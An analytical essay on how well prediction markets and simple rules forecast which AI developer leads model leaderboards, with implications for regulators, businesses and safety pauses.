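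The traders had some luck, though. If the true chances had matched their forecast, it would have scored about 0.73 on average, hardly better than an even split. It scored 0.54 because their narrow favourite won. If xAI had won, the forecast would have scored 1.02.

The next forecast was poor. In early January 2026, *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* had Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and was first at the end of March. The traders' score was 1.57, about twice as bad as equal odds for each company would have scored. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* includes a snapshot from shortly before the market closed, when traders had Anthropic at 99.5%, but by then they could see the leaderboard.

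The simplest forecast is that today's leader will stay ahead. In January 2025 Google and OpenAI were tied for first, so this rule would have split the probability between them.

| Forecast | Winner | Traders' score | Even split among four | Today's leader stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, for the end of December | Google | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| January 2026, for the end of March | Anthropic | 1.57 | 0.75 | 2.00 |

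Two forecasts can't show that traders are bad at this. An event with a 3.6% chance does happen about once in 28 times.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) provides more data on the simple rule. It lists the company that won Polymarket's contract each month from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won the first six months, Anthropic the next eight and Google the last. The table shows how often the leader at the end of one month was also the leader some months later, and does the same for Epoch AI's index from February 2024 to May 2026.

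| Months ahead | Rule correct on Arena | Rule correct on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 27 |
| 3 | 8 of 12 | 15 of 25 |
| 6 | 2 of 9 | 14 of 22 |

One month ahead, the rule is hard to beat. Six months ahead, it was usually wrong on Arena, but that result comes from nine overlapping periods and only two changes of leader. It did better on Epoch AI's index because OpenAI led most of the time. Someone who named OpenAI every month would have been right at 21 of 28 month-ends, but nobody knew in February 2024 that OpenAI would be the best choice.

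The two columns often show different leaders. At the end of December 2025, Google was first on Arena and OpenAI was first on Epoch AI's index. Three months later, Anthropic was first on Arena and OpenAI was still first on the index. Arena reflects what voters like, and Polymarket uses the Arena ranking without "style control", which adjusts for things like length and formatting. A forecast of "the best AI model" means little unless it specifies the measure.

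Predicting which model will lead is even harder than predicting which company will. Kalshi, a rival prediction market, offers contracts on particular models instead of companies. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models it had listed finished first.

*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, published by the forecasting company FutureSearch around the start of 2026, ranked five developers on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average rank (2.0), followed by Anthropic (2.6) and OpenAI (2.8). But FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automation, and picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year despite ranking it last on both data and compute.

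That looked like a good pick in mid-November, because Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up also supports FutureSearch's main reason, that AI would accelerate Anthropic's research. But Google held the top three places on Arena on 24 November, so the average rank that FutureSearch set aside would have given the right answer there.

The forecast is weaker as evidence that a developer can win without compute. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 put Anthropic third of the five in compute, well ahead of xAI, which FutureSearch had ranked second. FutureSearch seems to have counted the chips that companies owned or planned to buy, whereas Epoch AI estimated what their AI labs were using.

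FutureSearch also didn't beat the simple rule that today's leader stays ahead. It already thought Anthropic had the best model when it made the forecast, so the rule would have produced the same pick. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast because it gave no probabilities, and its headline would have been the same whether Anthropic's chance was 40% or 90%.

### The contenders, the pace and the order

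Although these odds predicted the winner badly, they did well at predicting which group of companies it would come from. Traders gave the four companies they thought most likely to win a combined chance of 91% in January 2025 and 98% in January 2026, and one of the four won each time. As forecasts that the winner would come from this group, these odds score 0.02 and almost 0. Predicting the group is much easier than predicting the winner, but for many purposes it is also more useful.

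The group of serious contenders can change. In January 2025 traders thought xAI more likely to win than Anthropic. In January 2026 they gave Moonshot less than a 1% chance of leading by March, though by July it had the third-best model on Artificial Analysis's index. But newcomers have usually come close to the lead before taking it, and a company needs a great deal of compute to get that close. A forecaster who reviews the list of serious contenders every few months is unlikely to miss the next leader.

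The overall pace has also been fairly predictable. A straight line fitted in mid-April 2025 to the scores of the first four record-setting reasoning models on Epoch AI's index would have predicted a top score of 164.5 on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out. The actual top score was 162.5, so after nearly 14 months, progress was about seven weeks behind the forecast.

A forecaster who instead extended the older, slower line from September 2024 would have predicted 143.7, almost 19 points too low. Extending a straight line works until a new method changes the slope, and nobody has shown that they can predict when that will happen.

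Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.3 for a new record-setting model. By 13 August no model had beaten June's record, and the trend line had risen to two points above it. This could be a slowdown or an ordinary gap between records.

The order within the group is much harder to predict because the leading models are so close in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between top models shrank in 2025, and that the best American and Chinese models were almost level. As a result, the leader on a given day is often the company that released a model most recently.

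Better information about the companies would improve forecasts less than one might expect. Suppose three companies are in contention and a forecaster knows that their true chances of leading are 50%, 25% and 25%. The forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.63, compared with 0.67 for someone who knows nothing and gives each company equal odds. The gain is small because the favourite would still lose half the time.

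Information about release dates and unreleased models would help more, because it bears directly on who will be ahead on a particular day, but companies keep most of it private.

### Plans that depend on one leader

Some plans for AI assume that the leader is known and will stay ahead. A government might concentrate its oversight on one company, or a business might build its products around one company's models for several years. Some people who worry about AI risks hope that a company with a comfortable lead will use it to slow down and work on safety.

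Focusing on one company misses others whose models are nearly as good. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could still buy an OpenAI model that scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index. Rules that apply to any developer whose models reach a certain level of ability don't require a forecast of who will be first. How many developers they cover depends on how quickly others catch up. The best open-weight models reach the leaders' level within months, so a rule written for three companies may soon have to cover many more.

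For a business, the main lesson is to make it easy to switch models, because the leader on Arena was usually a different company six months later. A business that can switch in a week doesn't need to predict who will lead. Signing a three-year contract means relying on such a prediction, and even people with money at stake have predicted badly.

To slow down without losing its lead, a developer has to know how far behind its closest rival is, and rivals don't reveal their unreleased models. If that rival is three months behind, a four-month pause gives it the lead, and it may not pause in turn. The length of a safe pause depends on the closest rival, however far behind the others are. A coordinated pause would avoid this problem, and negotiators would need to know only who the contenders are.

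These arguments would be weaker if one developer found a large insight and kept it secret, or if its models sped up its research in a way rivals couldn't match. Hanson thought it was possible for one small project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, but that people paid this possibility too much attention. It would be less extreme for one large developer to pull ahead of the others, and FutureSearch's forecast for Anthropic relied on a mild version of this.

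Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models and research would probably see the first signs of a lasting lead. Everyone else could watch how long rivals take to match each new advance. If a developer made a jump as big as o1-preview's and no rival came close for a year, forecasts naming a single leader would deserve much more confidence than they do now.
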